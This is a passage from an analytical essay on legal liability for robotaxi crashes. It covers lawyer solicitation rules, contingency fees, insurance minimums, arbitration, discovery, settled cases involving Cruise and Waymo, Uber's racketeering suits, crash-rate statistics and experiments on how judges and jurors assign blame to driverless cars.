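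Nearly every state forbids lawyers, and people acting on their behalf, from seeking paid work from strangers in person or by live phone call. Some states make it a crime. In California, a "runner" or "capper" who brings in clients for a lawyer can go to jail for up to a year. In Texas, soliciting accident victims can be a felony called barratry.

Lawyers may legally advertise, and the Supreme Court has protected their advertising as free speech since 1977. Sweat (2026), in *Waymo Robotaxis in Los Angeles*, gives a typical example, a web page where an injury lawyer explains who may be liable when a robotaxi hits someone. States can still limit how soon a lawyer approaches a victim. Florida makes lawyers wait 30 days before writing to a victim, and the Supreme Court upheld that rule by five votes to four in 1995. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected that the other side's insurers and lawyers could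 contact the victim during those 30 days. His objection is stronger for robotaxis, because the company can have video of the crash before the ambulance arrives.

People also use the phrase for any injury lawyer who advertises, or for any claim they think is weak. Cowan's July 2026 guide for plaintiffs' lawyers describes ordinary litigation steps, although its title, about getting "way more money" on Waymo cases, invites the label. How a lawyer found a client has little to do with whether the client has a good case. For example, Ohralik's clients were really hurt by an uninsured driver.

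### What a lawyer can earn, and which victims get one

The main argument in defense of injury lawyers is that contingency fees let people without savings sue. The lawyer usually advances the expenses and, if the case fails, loses that money and earns no fee. This also discourages hopeless claims, because a lawyer who takes many of them will go broke.

A weakness of this defense is that contingency fees depend on the amount recovered rather than the work done, so a lawyer can earn a third of a policy limit that an insurer would have paid after one letter. Lawyers may also prefer a quick settlement to a better one that takes two more years.

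The table shows how the money changes with the defendant. It uses a one-third legal fee and a $30,000 policy limit, the legal minimum for one injured person in California and Texas. It also assumes $100,000 of expert work to prove a software defect. The $100,000 is only an illustration, and a case needing several engineers could easily cost more.

| Claim | Most the victim can realistically collect | Lawyer's fee | Expert costs at risk |
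|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 injury, careless driver with a $30,000 limit | $30,000 | $10,000 | little |
| $40,000 injury, robotaxi ran a red light | $40,000 | $13,333 | little |
| $40,000 injury, hidden software defect | $40,000 | $13,333 | $100,000 |
| The invented crash, software defect | $420,000 | $140,000 | $100,000 |

In a suit against the driver, the lawyer's fee is $10,000 whether the victim broke a wrist or will never walk again. The insurer will not pay more, so the lawyer has no reason to spend money proving the full extent of the victim's injuries. In a suit against the company, the lawyer earns 33 cents on each additional dollar of proven loss.

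That helps only victims with large losses. The third person in the table would lose money even after winning, because the experts would cost more than the award. Someone with the same injury from a robotaxi that ran a red light could find a lawyer fairly easily, because a video of the traffic signal proves the case. This difference is the practical argument for treating the company as the driver in everyday crashes.

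Even the pedestrian in the invented crash is a risky client. Suppose her lawyer recovers the expert costs out of her award if she wins, and loses them if she doesn't. The case breaks even for the lawyer when:

**p × F = (1 − p) × E**

With a fee of $140,000 and expert costs of $100,000, a lawyer with about a 42% chance of winning would earn nothing on average for what may be hundreds of hours of work. A careful lawyer would want to see the company's test records before committing to the case, but usually cannot get them without suing.

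### How much insurance a driverless fleet must carry

California, Nevada and Arizona require $5 million for driverless testing, more than 160 times the $30,000 minimum for a motorist. California also requires $5 million from companies that have moved beyond testing, though a company can post a bond or show that it can pay the money itself. Florida requires only $1 million of liability coverage while a driverless car is available for rides. Texas's 2017 law on automated driving required only the coverage that any car must have.

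These minimums matter little when the defendant is Waymo, because its parent company, Alphabet, could pay almost any award. They matter more for a small company that might go bankrupt after a bad crash. Even $5 million might not be enough if a robotaxi drove into a line of people waiting for a bus.

High coverage also attracts claims. California requires a $1 million policy for ride-hailing trips, and Uber believes that lawyers and clinics exploit the coverage. Uber told a court that insurance takes about 45% of every fare in Los Angeles County.

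### Who can sue in court and who must arbitrate

A person hurt by a robotaxi may not be allowed to sue in court. Companies write forced arbitration into the terms that customers accept in the app, so a private arbitrator decides the claim, without a jury and with almost no right of appeal. Whether an injured person can sue therefore depends on whether they were a customer.

A Waymo account holder almost certainly has to arbitrate. Cowan, who signed up for Waymo in March 2026, considers the arbitration clause enforceable because the app displays it clearly and requires users to click to agree. The hearing takes place in the county of the user's billing address. Uber passengers can often sue the human driver in court as well as arbitrate against Uber, but Waymo passengers have no driver to sue.

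**A guest**, someone riding on a friend's account, is harder to classify. Waymo (2023) stated in its rider terms that anyone who uses the service agrees to them, "including as a guest in a ride requested by another user," and made the account holder responsible for getting guests to agree. But a guest may never have seen the terms. Cowan expects the answer to depend on facts such as whether the guest knew of the clause, had ridden often before, or was a child.

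A bystander without a Waymo account has not agreed to arbitrate and can sue in court. A pedestrian with the app on her phone may have a harder time getting into court. The arbitration agreement in Uber's *U.S. Terms of Use* covers accidents that injure "you or anyone else" in connection with the customer's use of the service. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court sent a couple's claim over an Uber crash to arbitration because someone had accepted updated terms on the wife's phone while ordering food. The couple said it was their young daughter. But the couple were passengers, and a court should be much less willing to apply ride terms to a customer who was crossing the street, since the accident had nothing to do with her use of the app.

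Other operators have similar terms. Avride's *Terms of Service* require individual arbitration, with some exceptions. People who book a Motional robotaxi through Uber have to follow Uber's arbitration agreement, according to Motional's *Uber Liability Waiver*.

Motional's separate *Liability Waiver* limits what the company owes a rider to the price of the ride, except in cases of gross negligence or injuries caused by a design defect in the car. A passenger hurt by a remote worker's carelessness might get back only her fare, while one who could prove that a software design defect caused her injury could claim full damages. Courts often refuse to enforce such limits when a company carries the public, so a lawyer would challenge this one. If the limit held, the passenger would have to bring a design defect claim, which is more expensive.

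Companies can lose in arbitration. *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (Sumagaysay, September 2026) reports that an arbitrator held Uber liable for a driver's negligence, rejecting its argument that it is not responsible for what a contractor does. Arbitration can also be faster, which helps people with small claims. Its greater drawback is for people outside the case, because arbitrators' decisions are not binding in later cases and often stay private, so they do little to settle the law or warn the public of a danger.

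A bystander can choose among several courts, including those where the crash happened. Waymo's terms send disputes that it does not arbitrate to courts in Santa Clara County, California, but those terms do not apply to her. Companies often try to move cases to federal court, which they can generally do when the two sides are from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A Californian who sues Waymo in a California court will usually stay there, because both sides are from the same state. State law then lets the jury in a strict liability case hear about later software updates. A victim in Texas or Arizona may end up in federal court, where the rule is much less favorable to victims.

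### Getting hold of the evidence

In an ordinary crash, the important evidence consists of witnesses, photographs and damaged cars, and either side can collect it. After a robotaxi crash, the company holds nearly all of it. Cowan therefore advises lawyers to send a preservation letter at once, telling the company to keep:

- the video and sensor data from the car
- the logs of what remote staff saw and did
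- the company's safety reports and its investigation reports.

Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has a duty to keep relevant evidence, and a judge can punish it for destroying any. A letter asking the company to preserve evidence prevents it from arguing later that it did not expect a lawsuit. Waymo's privacy policy allows it to keep customers' information for reasons that include resolving disputes and conducting investigations, but does not oblige it to do so. Losing evidence can also hurt a company's case with a jury, as the missing crash file in *Benavides* suggests.

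Companies often refuse to hand over internal reports by claiming they are privileged, meaning confidential because they were prepared for a lawsuit. Cowan responds that robotaxi companies routinely write many safety reports to satisfy regulators, and that a report the company would have written anyway is not privileged.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Cowan notes that Waymo has more than 100 patents, but that they generally don't contain the information a plaintiff needs. A court will not usually let a company withhold central evidence just because it is secret. Instead, the judge issues a protective order, which lets the victim's lawyers and experts see the material but not share it. Cowan tells lawyers to resist orders that are too broad. A broad order also helps the company in later lawsuits, because the next victim's lawyer has to pay to discover the same facts again.

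Lawyers then take depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath before trial. In an ordinary crash case, the main witness would be the driver. When the only defendant is a company, it has to choose employees who can speak for it on subjects such as software updates, remote-assistance training, maintenance and how long it keeps data. These witnesses have usually prepared with the company's lawyers, and they rarely admit a mistake as plainly as George McGee did after his Autopilot crash.

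Cowan would use all this mainly to show that people at the company were careless, for example by sending cars out in unsafe conditions, training remote staff badly or ignoring earlier incidents. Widen and Koopman instead propose a negligence claim in which the jury only has to decide whether the car drove badly. Cowan's claim is more likely to succeed under today's law because it doesn't ask a court to treat software as a driver. But it needs far more discovery, so it helps people with small claims less.

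### Why companies settle

A driver is normally in one injury lawsuit in a lifetime, while a robotaxi company expects hundreds. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the law professor Marc Galanter explained how this helps the frequent litigant. It can settle the cases that might set a bad precedent and go to trial in those it expects to win, so over time the published decisions come to favor it.

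Settlements usually require the victim to keep the amount secret. This often benefits the victim, because the company will pay more for secrecy. But other victims cannot find out what similar claims are worth, and adjusters cannot develop the shared formulas that make ordinary car claims cheap to resolve.

No jury appears to have returned a verdict against a company over a crash in which its car was driving with nobody supervising it. *Benavides* concerned driver assistance, which a human must supervise. Most of what is known about claims against companies that build driverless cars comes from lawsuits that never reached trial.

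### Nilsson v. General Motors

In December 2017, Oscar Nilsson was riding his motorcycle behind a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt in San Francisco. The car, owned by General Motors' driverless car company, Cruise, began to change lanes, and Nilsson moved forward to pass it. According to his lawsuit, the Bolt then "suddenly veered back" into his lane and knocked him down, injuring his neck and shoulder (Cook, 2018, *GM sued by motorcyclist injured in crash involving self-driving car*). A test driver was in the car but reportedly had no hands on the wheel.

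GM did not deny that the car had started to change lanes and then stopped, according to The Drive's *GM and Motorcyclist Struck by Cruise Test Vehicle Settle Lawsuit*. But GM gave regulators a different account of the collision. Engadget's *GM settles with motorcyclist over accident with self-driving Bolt* (2018) summarizes the company's report, in which Nilsson rode between two lines of cars, merged into the middle lane, brushed against the side of the Cruise car and fell over. The police blamed Nilsson for trying to pass on the right when it was not safe.

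GM and Nilsson told the court at the end of May 2018 that they had settled, about four months after Nilsson sued (Insurance Journal, 2018). Neither admitted fault, and the amount is not public.

A driver's insurer with a police report on its side would probably have offered Nilsson very little, but a company can have good reasons to pay, so this case does not necessarily show that companies are easy targets. If defending a case through trial would cost $200,000, settling for less saves money even when the company expects to win. GM also avoided a ruling on whether a company can be negligent as a driver, and avoided handing over Cruise's records. And it could have lost at trial despite the police report, because a jury could have found that a careful driver does not start a lane change and then swerve back without checking for motorcycles.

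### Hanki v. Waymo

On February 16, 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco pulled over to let out four passengers, and one of them opened a rear door into a bicycle lane. Jenifer Hanki, who was cycling in the lane, hit the door and was thrown sideways into a second Waymo that was moving across the lane to drop off its own passengers. This account comes from *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages*, which her lawyers, Stephenson and Noosha (2025), filed in a San Francisco court in June 2025.

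The passenger who opened the door seems to have been the careless one, and if the car had been an ordinary taxi, a cyclist might have sued both the passenger and the driver. Hanki sued only Waymo and Alphabet by name. Her lawyers argue that the first car stopped where signs prohibited it, and that Waymo's "Safe Exit" system, which is supposed to warn passengers about approaching cyclists, failed. The passengers left the scene, and the lawyers accuse Waymo of encouraging them to leave and declining to identify them.

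The negligence and product liability claims are fairly conventional. The traffic laws that Hanki's lawyers cite exist partly to keep cyclists safe, so a violation would be strong evidence of carelessness. The thousands of parking tickets that Waymo's cars have received in San Francisco might also help show that the company knew its cars stopped illegally, if enough of them were for blocking bicycle lanes or similar violations.

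Hanki's lawyers also claim intentional battery and intentional infliction of emotional distress, arguing that Waymo knew to a "substantial certainty" that its drop-offs would injure cyclists and continued because changing them would cost money. This is a much weaker argument, because courts generally want proof that the defendant knew a particular person or small group would be hurt. Any company with a large enough fleet, including a railroad or delivery firm, can be nearly certain that it will eventually injure someone. The argument could still help Hanki, because it supports her request for punitive damages and lets her lawyers ask about Waymo's whole business.

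Her lawyers could hardly have made such a claim against a taxi driver. When the only defendant is a company, a dispute about one car door expands to include how the company decides where its cars stop.

### The Cruise pedestrian

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light, and a Cruise robotaxi then ran over her, according to Local News Matters' *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car* (2024). The robotaxi stopped but did not detect her underneath, and it dragged her when it tried to pull over.

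If two human drivers had been involved, the second driver might have owed her little, since she landed in front of the car without warning. But a careful driver who had just run over someone would not drive on, so Cruise was responsible for the injuries from the dragging whatever had happened before. The first driver had disappeared, and under California's shared-fault rule Cruise might also have had to pay that driver's share of her medical costs and lost pay. Cruise settled with the woman privately, and the press reported in 2024 that it paid $8 million or more.

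Because Cruise left the dragging out of what it told regulators, it faced more than fines. It lost its California permits and its leaders, and cut about a quarter of its staff, Fortune (2024) reported. The state was considering a fine of up to $1.5 million, and Cruise offered $75,000. Cruise later agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors postponed the case while the company cooperated and sent them annual reports. Prosecutors credited Cruise for its prompt internal investigation, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

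The Cruise case gives a victim's lawyer a reason to ask for the complete recording and not accept a clip, because the first part of the video made the company look almost blameless.

### When the video helps the company

Recordings also defeat bad claims, and robotaxis record far more than ordinary cars. In June 2026 an SUV moving at high speed hit the back of a Waymo car that had stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to the hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces this account, which Waymo gave to the federal regulator. If the video matches the account, a lawyer who watched it would be unlikely to sue Waymo on the driver's behalf.

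In a similar report from Atlanta in October 2026, Waymo told the regulator that its car had stopped to make way for a pickup truck going the wrong way down a one-way street, and that the truck's trailer then scraped the car. The Machine Record describes the passenger's injuries as minor and "alleged." The recording would make it hard for the passenger to blame Waymo but would be excellent evidence against the truck's driver.

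A robotaxi's cameras and records make some well-known frauds much harder. If a driver pulls in front of the robotaxi and brakes suddenly to cause a rear-end collision, its cameras would record it. If people who were never in the vehicle claim to have been injured in it, the booking records and cabin camera would show that they weren't there. The car's data also shows how hard the impact was, which is useful when someone claims a severe injury from a gentle bump.

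But a camera can't record whether a person's back hurts. A passenger in a real but minor crash can exaggerate her pain, and a clinic can charge too much for treating it. Most of Uber's complaints are about this kind of exaggeration and overcharging.

### Are the claims inflated?

There is good evidence that criminals stage crashes to collect from companies. Since 2019, federal prosecutors in New Orleans have charged more than 60 people over a scheme in which drivers deliberately hit large trucks and then claimed for injuries. Dozens pleaded guilty. The owners of large trucks carry far more insurance than motorists do.

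Uber has sued lawyers and clinics in New York, Florida, Pennsylvania and California, accusing them of a more sophisticated fraud. It sued under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law against organized crime that lets a successful plaintiff collect three times its losses. In the California case, filed in July 2025, Uber accuses Los Angeles lawyers of sending passengers with slight or nonexistent injuries to chosen clinics, which then submitted inflated bills. One bill was ten times the normal amount, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Uber believes the $1 million insurance policy attracted the lawyers and clinics.

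Judges have disagreed about whether these cases can go forward:

- **New York.** Judge Orelia Merchant dismissed the suit in August 2026. Uber had described 17 schemes involving different groups of lawyers and doctors, and she found no sign that they shared a plan. As Insurance Journal's *Judge Nixes Uber’s RICO Suit Alleging NY Lawyers, Doctors Conspired* (2026) recounts, she saw "routine medical referrals" in much of what Uber described. Three of the five injury cases Uber relied on were also still pending, so nobody could yet say what it had lost.
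- **Pennsylvania.** Judge Mark Kearney let Uber and FedEx proceed in May 2026 against a Philadelphia law firm that had filed dozens of suits against them in four years. Insurance Journal's *Uber and FedEx Get Green Light for Racketeering Suit Against Lawyers, Doctors* (2026) reports that the two companies gave specific examples of false records, though he noted that the lawyers might yet turn out to be right. He later ruled that Uber could sue even though its insurer had paid its legal fees, according to Law360's *Pa. Firm Can't Toss Uber's RICO Claims Over Insurer Payouts*.
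- **California.** A Los Angeles judge refused to dismiss most of the case, finding it plausible that two injury firms had schemed with a surgeon to run up medical costs, as Law360's *Uber Gets Greenlight On Most Fraud Claims Against LA Firms* reports. One of the lawyers, Jacob Emrani, then cited the New York decision and asked her to reconsider. She appeared skeptical at a hearing in September, according to Daily Journal's *Judge skeptical of Emrani bid to revisit Uber RICO ruling* (2026).

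When judges let such a case continue, they assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide only whether those allegations would amount to a violation. Uber has not yet proved its accusations against these lawyers at trial. The New York judge did not find that the injuries were real.

The lawyers deny wrongdoing and say that Uber wants to frighten them. John Hueston, who represents Emrani, told the court that a $150 billion company was trying to "exhaust" the lawyers who hold it accountable. *Uber's assault on civil justice*, a column in the Daily Journal, warns that victims will be unable to find lawyers if taking a case against Uber means risking a racketeering suit. The lawyers also rely on the constitutional right to petition the courts. That argument helped defeat Ford in March 2026, when a different Los Angeles judge dismissed its RICO suit against lawyers it accused of inflating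 their fees in defective-car cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ford RICO Lawsuit Over Los Angeles Lawyers' Billing Tossed* (2026).

Both concerns are reasonable. A false medical record is fraud, whether or not a lawyer later uses it in a lawsuit. But the threat of triple damages will also worry honest lawyers, many of whom regularly send clients to the same doctors because the clients lack insurance and few doctors will wait for payment until a case ends. A well-documented case against one clinic is a fairer way to fight fraud than a suit against a loose group of firms.

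Nobody seems to have produced evidence of staged or systematically inflated claims against robotaxi companies. Uber's cases all concern cars with human drivers. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because robotaxi fleets are still small and the conduct in Uber's California case went on for years before the company sued. Robotaxis are poor targets for staged crashes, but billing fraud after a real crash would work almost as well against them as it does against Uber.

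### The fight over lawyers' fees in California

Uber also sponsored a ballot measure for November 2026 that would have capped lawyers' fees in California car-accident cases at 25% of what the client recovers. Uber argued that lawyers inflate medical bills to increase settlements and then keep too much of the money. Trial lawyers responded with a measure that would have made ride-hailing companies more liable for sexual assaults during rides. The two sides raised tens of millions of dollars.

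They reached a deal in June 2026 and withdrew both measures. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the resulting law, SB 623. It limits what doctors can charge when they treat a patient in exchange for a share of a later settlement with a ride-hailing company, and what investors can earn by buying those claims from doctors. It does not change lawyers' fees. The law applies only to accidents after January 1, 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom blesses Uber ballot measure truce*. It may not cover Waymo's own service, because Waymo carries passengers in California under a different type of license from Uber's.

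The lawyers' main argument against the fee cap was that it would make small or difficult cases unprofitable. The invented crash supports this. At 25%, the fee on $420,000 falls from $140,000 to $105,000, and the chance of winning that the lawyer needs to break even rises from about 42% to 49%. The cap would save the pedestrian $35,000 if she won, but it would also make lawyers less likely to take her case. But a client with a simple claim that settles for the policy limit after a few letters would gain from a lower fee and would probably still find a lawyer.

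SB 623 is the better approach because it targets the bills that Uber says are false and does not reduce every victim's chance of finding a lawyer.

### The invented crash

The pedestrian was not a passenger, so she can sue in court unless the company persuades a judge that terms she once accepted in its app apply to her. Her lawyer would send the company a written demand within days for the car's recordings and the test records for the software it released a month later. The video shows her stepping out without looking, which will probably hurt her on one point, but whether she has a case will depend on the test records.

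Suppose those records leave her with an even chance of winning $420,000, which makes the claim worth $210,000 on average. If a trial would require $100,000 for experts, any settlement above $110,000 is better for her side than a trial. If the company would spend $200,000 defending itself, any settlement below $410,000 is better for the company. The two sides would very likely settle between those amounts and keep the figure secret.

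If her losses had been $40,000 instead of $600,000, she would probably never have found out what was in the test records.

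## Whether companies pay more than drivers do now

For the same injury, a robotaxi company may have to pay many times what a motorist's insurer would. But a company whose cars crash less often has fewer victims to pay, so a fair comparison uses the cost of liability per mile driven rather than the size of one large award.

### A formula for the cost

Three numbers determine that cost:

**cost per mile = C × S × A**

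C is the number of crashes per mile. S is the share of those crashes in which the driver's insurer or the company pays somebody. A is the average payment, excluding the cost of defending the claim.

Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance, and their insurers pay an average of $40,000 in 50 of them, for a total of $2 million. Suppose driverless cars have 20 crashes over the same distance, and their company pays an average of $100,000 in 15 of them, for a total of $1.5 million. The company pays in a larger share of crashes and pays two and a half times as much each time, but it spends $500,000 less overall. Its average payment would have to reach about $133,000 to match the insurers' total.

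If driverless cars crash 80% less often, S × A can rise fivefold before the company pays more than drivers do. In the example, S × A rises 3.75-fold, because S is 1.5 times as high and A is 2.5 times as high.

### How often the cars crash

Waymo publishes the largest comparison of crash rates between driverless cars and human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026. The cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent, 3 instead of an expected 58.

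Waymo built the benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for the places where its cars run, giving more weight to the neighborhoods where they drive most. Its choices deserve scrutiny because the company has a stake in the result. The most important is its assumption that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to police. Without that assumption, the benchmark falls to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to about 74%.

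Critics also say that the average driver is too low a standard for driverless cars, since the average includes drunk drivers. This objection matters less when comparing what companies and drivers pay than when a court is judging one crash, because insurers also pay for crashes that drunk drivers cause.

Two omissions matter more for liability. To match police data, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. The comparison therefore excludes a cyclist who swerves around a robotaxi and hits a wall, though that cyclist may well sue. It also covers only surface streets, so it offers no evidence about freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven into closed lanes.

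The best outside check comes from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Its researchers examined 736 crashes that companies reported to regulators from 2021 to 2024, and judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police than human drivers did over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

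The overall injury figures agree closely, but the results for individual cities differ. In San Francisco, the institute found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies count different crashes in different years, so both could be right. But Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles, and if the San Francisco benchmark is too high, Waymo's cars would look considerably safer than they are.

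Neither study gives a crash rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes this limit and one way around it. Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding avoided the need for mileage by comparing 2,100 crashes of automated and assisted cars with 35,113 crashes of human-driven cars under matched conditions. They found the automated and assisted cars less likely to crash in most conditions, but their sample mixes driverless cars with cars that only assist a driver, so it is weak evidence about robotaxis.

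A reduction of about 80% in injury crashes looks like a fair estimate for Waymo's cars on city streets, but it would be optimistic for a company that has just started.

### What insurance claims show

Crash counts include many crashes that someone else caused. Liability claims are a better measure of what a company pays, because people file them only when they want money from the company or its insurer.

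Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, studied such claims with Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that the study found nine claims for property damage and two for injuries over 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles, which were 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers in the same areas would have had. Human drivers would therefore have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. Waymo (2024) reported 86% and 90% fewer claims than people driving newer cars with automatic braking and similar features.

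Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate. By the usual statistical test, the true rate could be as high as about seven claims over that distance, which would still be a reduction of about 70%. Californians also have two years to sue over an injury, so some claims from those miles may have been filed later. The count also leaves out how much each claim cost.

Even so, the study contains a hint about S. If people held Waymo responsible for a larger share of its crashes than they hold human drivers responsible for theirs, claims would have fallen less than crashes, but they seem to have fallen at least as much.

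One likely reason is that many of the remaining crashes are rear-end collisions, for which the law usually blames the driver behind. They make up about half of the injury crashes in Waymo's 2026 figures, and its cars have reduced them by only 48%. A robotaxi waiting at a red light can do little about a car coming up behind it too fast.

Insurers still find it hard to price coverage for these fleets. Jang studied 648 Waymo crashes, many of them minor, over about 116 million miles in four cities. The crash rate ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. An insurer has to decide how much weight to give each city's own record and how much to give the average for all four. Jang gives Austin's record a weight of only 12%, which lowers its estimated rate from 10.2 to about 6.1.

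Each software release may also change how the cars drive, so past crashes don't predict future ones well. Jang's range for a hypothetical launch in Boston is 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles. The middle estimate, 1.2, is below the rate in every city where Waymo already operates, so the width of the range is the more useful result. An insurer will charge extra for that much uncertainty, and a company's premiums could exceed its eventual losses for years.

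### Whether people blame the machine more

Most of the evidence on how courts might treat driverless cars comes from experiments with invented crashes. Rachlinski and Wistrich ran the most relevant ones, because their subjects were 967 judges, nearly all trial judges, attending training conferences in the United States and Canada.

In the experiment on fault, 531 judges read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking pedestrian who had glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had blinded the driver in one version and the car's sensors in the other. The judges learned that the same company ran both kinds of taxi and that the two had similar accident rates. On average, they put 52% of the fault on the taxi when it was driverless and 43% when it had a driver.

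In those judges' states, a victim who bears more than half the fault collects nothing. When the taxi drove itself, 67% of the judges would have let the pedestrian collect something, compared with 51% when a person drove. S in the formula would be about 1.3 times as high for the driverless taxi.

The gap in fault between the human driver and the driverless taxi depends partly on which human the judges had in mind. In versions that named the driver, judges gave Brad 39% of the fault, DeShawn 43% and Bonnie 47%. The difference between Bonnie and the driverless taxi was small enough to be chance.

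A company might even pay for crashes its car did not cause. Julian De Freitas and colleagues asked people to judge crashes in which the driverless car was not at fault. According to *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, a summary by PAVE, a coalition that explains automated vehicles to the public, participants tended to imagine that a human in control would have avoided the collision. They concluded that the technology had kept the occupant from acting, and held its maker more liable than either the driver or the maker of an ordinary car. This was more common among people who distrust driverless cars. If jurors reason this way, the front-to-rear collisions that now cost Waymo little could become expensive.

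Other researchers have found a less consistent pattern. In Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2024), *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, people judged driverless cars and human drivers in the same six scenarios and blamed the cars more in five. In the sixth they blamed the human much more, apparently because they thought a person could have seen the danger coming.

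Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no bias against machines. Across three studies, people blamed whoever had broken a rule, human or machine. If this is right, companies face little risk from jurors' attitudes as long as their cars obey the traffic laws. This may be compatible with Rachlinski and Wistrich's result. The taxi in their study was blinded by glare, so a judge could reasonably blame it a lot or a little, and a dislike of machines has more influence when the facts leave fault open.

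### When a human was also driving

The experimental results conflict most for cars that share the driving with a human. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery asked people eligible for jury service about a car that handed control to its driver just before a crash. They put most of the fault on the driver, and less on the machine, its developers and the company, even when the driver had almost no chance of preventing the crash.

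Avery found that people divided the blame equally when one human handed control to another. The more capable of moral choices they thought someone was, the more they blamed that person, which helps the maker of a machine that nobody sees as a moral agent. Teaching people how badly humans perform after a handover seemed to correct part of the bias.

Rachlinski and Wistrich review an experiment that supports the same conclusion. When a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

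Peng Liu and Yong Du found the opposite. In four experiments, people blamed the automation and its creators more than the driver, and thought victims of its crashes should receive more compensation. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes their finding as applying to cars that a human supervises, such as a Tesla on Autopilot.

Differences in the questions may explain some of the conflict. Avery had people divide the blame for one crash among several parties, and a driver who had just received control was an obvious one to blame. Liu and Du also had people compare separate crashes, some caused by automation and some by people. A real jury has to do both, since it divides fault among the defendants and also decides how badly the company behaved. The *Benavides* jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, as Avery's results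 would suggest, but awarded punitive damages only against Tesla.

Without a driver, the company loses the person who would have taken most of the blame. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* reports that 396 participants put little blame on the users of fully driverless cars and a lot on manufacturers and the government. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai found across seven experiments with 2,668 participants that people held passengers in driverless cars more responsible than ordinary taxi passengers, because they expected passengers in driverless cars to foresee the risks. But a court would rarely make a passenger pay for the car's driving, so blaming passengers is unlikely to save a robotaxi company much.

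### How much judges award

Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 436 other judges a simpler task. A taxi had hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk, leaving her with a concussion and lasting memory problems. The company had accepted full responsibility and settled her medical costs and lost pay, so the judges only had to decide how much to award for her pain and suffering.

The judges awarded an average of $330,000 when the taxi was driverless, 29% more than the $256,000 they awarded when a person drove. The median was $100,000 in both versions. The difference in averages came mostly from the smallest and largest awards. When the taxi was driverless, 6% of judges awarded nothing and 13% awarded $1 million or more, compared with 13% and 9% when a person drove. Only the difference in zero awards was statistically significant by itself, though a test of all the awards together also found an effect.

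Republican judges accounted for most of the gap, awarding an average of $365,000 against the driverless taxi and $172,000 against the other. Democratic judges awarded an average of $430,000 and $409,000, respectively.

The company was the same in both versions, so its wealth cannot explain the gap. Rachlinski and Wistrich argue on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that it may be reasonable to expect more care from a technology firm than from a taxi driver, but that valuing an identical injury more highly probably reflects hostility to new technology. Some judges may instead have pictured the driverless taxi hitting the woman at full speed, since human drivers often brake at the last moment.

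### Do juries punish wealth?

The human-driven taxi that the judges considered also belonged to a company, so the experiment measures only the effect of replacing a company's driver with software. Most crashes today involve private motorists, and replacing a private motorist with a company may have a further effect.

Valerie Hans and David Ermann tested whether people judge corporations and individuals differently in *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing* (1989). They told students about workers who fell ill from toxic waste while clearing a vacant lot. Some students read that a Mr. Jones had hired the workers, and others read that the Jones Corporation had. The students judged the corporation more reckless for doing the same thing and recommended higher awards against it.

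Lawyers often call this the "deep pockets" effect, meaning that juries award more because the defendant can afford it. In 1996 Robert MacCoun tested that explanation by giving people who were waiting for jury duty summaries of injury cases in which the defendant was a poor individual, a wealthy individual or a corporation. Participants treated corporations more harshly than wealthy individuals, but they treated rich and poor individuals alike, so wealth alone didn't seem to matter.

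Hans's interviews with jurors from real business cases, in *Business on Trial* (2000), suggest a different reason. Many jurors were suspicious of plaintiffs and worried about excessive awards, but they expected a business to know more and take more care than an ordinary person. That expectation seems sensible for a company that has recorded its cars driving hundreds of millions of miles.

The gap is wider in actual verdicts than in the experiments. In a 1985 RAND study of jury trials in Cook County, Illinois, Audrey Chin and Mark Peterson found that severely injured people won several times as much from corporations as from individuals. The Justice Department's 2005 survey found an even larger gap between product and car-accident awards. Neither gap proves that juries are biased, since lawyers have little reason to prove a client's full losses against a motorist with a small insurance policy.

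### The end of the policy limit

That small policy may matter more than anything jurors think about machines, because a large company has to pay the whole award.

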